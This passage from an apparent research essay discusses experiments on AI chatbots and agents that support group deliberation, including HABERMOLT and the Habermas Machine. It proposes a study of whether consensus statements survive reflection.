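They then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in their groups, and rated it a third time. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay neutral. It helped people put their position into words, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It didn't supply facts, so people who asked for them had to look them up.

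The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, which is based on Habermas's ideas about good argument. It scores seven features of a discussion, including how well people justify their claims, how they treat counterarguments, and whether they try to build consensus. Groups that talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The gains came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection made no detectable difference.

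The same language model, Google's Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so seven minutes with the chatbot may have led people to write in a way that Gemma rates highly. Li and colleagues compared Gemma's scores with those of a second model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement.

The chatbot changed when people moved more than how far they moved.

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
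|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against in that time | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change from first to last rating (seven-point scale) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Fall in the gap between a group's most opposed members during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who talked to the chatbot reconsidered earlier, and the others caught up once they began talking to each other. The direction of change also didn't differ between the three conditions. The gap between opponents narrowed most in the chatbot groups, but the significance tests Li and colleagues report for this show only whether the gap narrowed within each condition, not whether it narrowed more in one condition than in another.

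These results are mildly reassuring for a group that has already endorsed a text, because better discussions did not lead people to noticeably different positions. But the groups never wrote or voted on a shared text, and the last survey came straight after the discussion, so the study did not measure what a group would agree to or how long the agreement would last. Revel and Pénigaud's original idea for such a tool, the "AI Reflector", also includes a synthesis of what people say, which the experiment left out.

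Unaided reflection may even make agreement harder to reach. People who answered the written questions took more extreme positions than those who watched the video, though the difference was small (0.14 standard deviations) and the analysis was exploratory. *Beyond argumentation*, which reports experiments with 5,000 participants, similarly found that a chatbot that asked people to give arguments for their position moderated extreme views on a gun policy more than reflective writing did.

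### Agents that deliberate for their users

HABERMOLT, the platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, also begins with a conversation between a person and a machine. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people then discussed the policy with each other, whereas on HABERMOLT the agent joins the discussion and its user need not take part.

At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes on the user to be sufficient. It ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own if it finds that an important position is missing. There are no rounds, and the platform recalculates the winner whenever a ranking changes.

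Users can correct anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them. But Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agent had given an opinion had ever revised one. Each agent had submitted only one ranking per deliberation. If a winning statement stays the same for months, its supporters may have thought about it and still agree, or they may never have looked at it.

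Even an edit is hard to interpret. Suppose Carl's agent ranks votes at 16 first and he changes the ranking. Either the agent misunderstood him, or he has changed his mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. Only a change of mind would show that reflection had altered the agreement, and the platform doesn't record which happened. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was when they make an edit.

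The platform therefore removes more reflection than it adds. A user may think harder about a question when interviewed on it, but agents draw most opinions from their notes, without an interview on the topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that an interview can steer people. Its example is a parent who leans towards banning social media for under-15s when asked about children's mental health, but against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the platform leaves most of the work of changing people's preferences to agents and cannot detect whether its users' own views have changed.

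They also tested whether the winning statements were specific enough to act on. They used ten methods to produce consensus statements from the opinions in ten deliberations. Two language models then judged how well each statement represented the agents' users, compared with a baseline text that a model wrote in a single step. They also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

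| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| HABERMOLT's own procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable, because naming an actor or a deadline loses some supporters. That would support the view that endorsed texts are merely the least objectionable ones. But the estimated loss of support depends on which model is the judge. With GPT as the judge, specific wording did far worse than HABERMOLT's procedure, while with Claude the difference was only six points. No users took part in the comparison.

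An agent might one day also predict what its user would conclude after studying the evidence. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested a version of this against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from participants' answers to the first survey, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Debating also did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than producing monologues did. For now, researchers who want to know what people would think after a deliberative poll still need to ask people who have taken part in one.

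### A direct test

No one appears to have given a group evidence and time to discuss a text it had endorsed, then asked the members to vote on it again. Participants in the Habermas Machine's groups do vote a second time, but within minutes and without new evidence.

A trial in the London borough of Camden has a timetable better suited to testing this. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how 41 residents discussed adult social care in three online sessions. The organisers then put the resulting ideas to other residents, and planned to bring the 41 back to reach their conclusions. Adding a vote on the same text before and after that last stage would test part of the question, though without a control group.

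The following design is an original proposal, which none of these researchers has made.

1. Groups of five write their opinions and endorse a statement with the Habermas Machine in the usual way.
2. Researchers write versions of the statement that make its vague clauses specific.
3. Half the groups, chosen at random, receive balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issue over two weekends. The other half wait for the same length of time.
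4. Every member writes a new opinion, and the machine drafts fresh statements from these.
5. Members rate and rank the original statement, the specific versions and the fresh statements, without knowing which is which.
6. They do so again three months later.

The waiting groups are essential because opinions change even without deliberation. Goyal and colleagues found that people's answers usually drew closer together when they just took a survey twice. The waiting groups also need new statements of their own, because drafting is partly random and the machine would produce a somewhat different text even if nobody had changed their mind.

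Researchers should write the specific versions before anyone reflects, so that they can't tailor the wording to the results. They would need at least two versions, such as the earlier examples of one politics lesson a term and a compulsory course, because any single way of filling in a vague clause may favour one side.

To find the clauses that need this treatment, they could use a measure from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. It treats a policy as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about how it applies to particular cases. If a share $\bar{x}$ of them judge that a case fits the policy, their disagreement is

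$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$$

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's score is the average over many cases. Suppose the voting-age group considers a school that teaches one politics lesson a term, and three members say that this counts as teaching politics "properly" while two say it doesn't. The disagreement is 0.96. If the statement had asked for one lesson a term, all five would give the same answer and the disagreement would be 0.

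Dong and colleagues used language models to simulate the people making these judgements, and applied the measure to statements from two large public discussions. Vaguer statements did not attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents, which is evidence against the idea that loose wording explains why people endorse consensus texts. But the researchers compared different statements, which differ in much more than vagueness. The proposed test would compare a vague text with specific versions of the same text, and would use statements that a machine had selected for predicted approval. Vague wording that wins support may be more common in those statements.

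### When one member changes his mind

In the earlier election between three statements, Amir, Beth and Carl ranked A (votes at 16) first, B (better civic education and a later review) second, and C (votes at 18) last. Dina and Evan ranked them in the opposite order, so A won by 3 votes to 2. Suppose Carl spends the two weekends learning how 16-year-olds make up their minds and reverses his ranking. C now beats both A and B by 3 to 2, so the group's text changes from votes at 16 to votes at 18.

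The other four members split 2 to 2 on every pair of statements, so the statement Carl ranks first wins. B therefore wins if Carl comes to prefer it to A, even if he doesn't completely reverse his position.

A change of winner is therefore a poor measure of how much a group has reconsidered, since it can happen when only one of the five members has changed their mind. It can also happen by accident. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 6.4% of the people who watched an unrelated video moved between for, neutral and against. If members of a group of five did so independently at that rate, at least one of them would move in 28% of groups. With the chatbot, the rate was 13.8%, which would raise that figure to 52%. Not every move would change the winner, but many would in a group split 3 to 2.

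Researchers should therefore mainly compare how much each member's agreement with the original statement changes in the reflecting groups and in the waiting groups. They should also report which statement wins, which still matters in practice because a developer who trains a model on the group's statement would now be training it to oppose votes at 16.

### What the three views predict

Suppose the original statement is "We support votes at 16 once schools teach politics properly." The three views lead to different expectations.

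| Text | It approximates reflective agreement | It is the least objectionable text now | There is no single will to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statement | Keeps its support after reflection | Loses more support after reflection than after waiting | Could keep or lose support |
| Specific versions | At least one wins broad support after reflection | Each loses some of the original's supporters, even after waiting | Several may win similar support |
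| Fresh statements | Recommend much the same policy as the original | Recommend something different after reflection, and members prefer it | Differ from one another, even after waiting |

On the reflective view, the statement only approximates what the group would agree to on reflection, so support for it can change somewhat without refuting the view. A more direct test would have members also rate the first draft, written before their critiques. If the critiques brought the text closer to reflective agreement, members who have studied the evidence should still prefer the revision to the first draft. If that preference disappears among members who reflected but persists among those who only waited, the critiques probably made the text more appealing at the time without bringing it closer to what members would think after reflection.

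The specific versions help explain why support falls. If, in both the waiting and the reflecting groups, Dina and Evan reject the version with one lesson a term, the word "properly" was hiding a disagreement that already existed. If members accept a specific version after waiting but reject it after reflection, something they learned changed their minds, perhaps that a compulsory course would take ten years to introduce. Either result would count against treating the original statement as the group's considered position, but clearer drafting could have prevented only the first.

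Testing the indeterminacy argument requires at least two new statements for each group, drafted from the same opinions by different models or chosen by different voting rules. If one statement recommends votes at 16 and the other a later review, and members endorse both equally, the procedure has decided the outcome. That could happen in every group, whether or not its members had reflected. The most informative result would be a difference between the groups that had reflected and those that had not. If the statements recommended the same policy more often in the groups that had reflected, reflection would be making the group's will more determinate, at least on that question.

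The effect of more reflection may well vary by question. Opinions on Brexit didn't change at all in the virtual citizens' assembly, so a group might still readily agree to the original text after two weekends of discussion. If the question were unfamiliar, the group might want to change the text after the first briefing.

Support for a statement may remain stable after reflection simply because people who have endorsed it want to stay consistent. To rule this out, researchers could add a third set of groups whose members write opinions at the start but don't see the statement until they have reflected. If these members endorse it as strongly as people who had voted for it before reflecting, the desire to stay consistent can't explain the result.

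Two weekends are also much less than ideal reflection, so the test would miss views that members would reach only after years of study. The vote three months later would at least show whether a change had lasted beyond the event. About half of the largest shifts in the American poll did not last.

The experiment would be large but not unusually so. If the original statement still had majority support in 80% of the waiting groups and 65% of the reflecting ones, researchers would need about 135 groups in each half, or 1,350 people in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Li and colleagues recruited slightly more people than that for a half-hour session. Most of the extra cost would come from the briefings, the experts and the two weekends.
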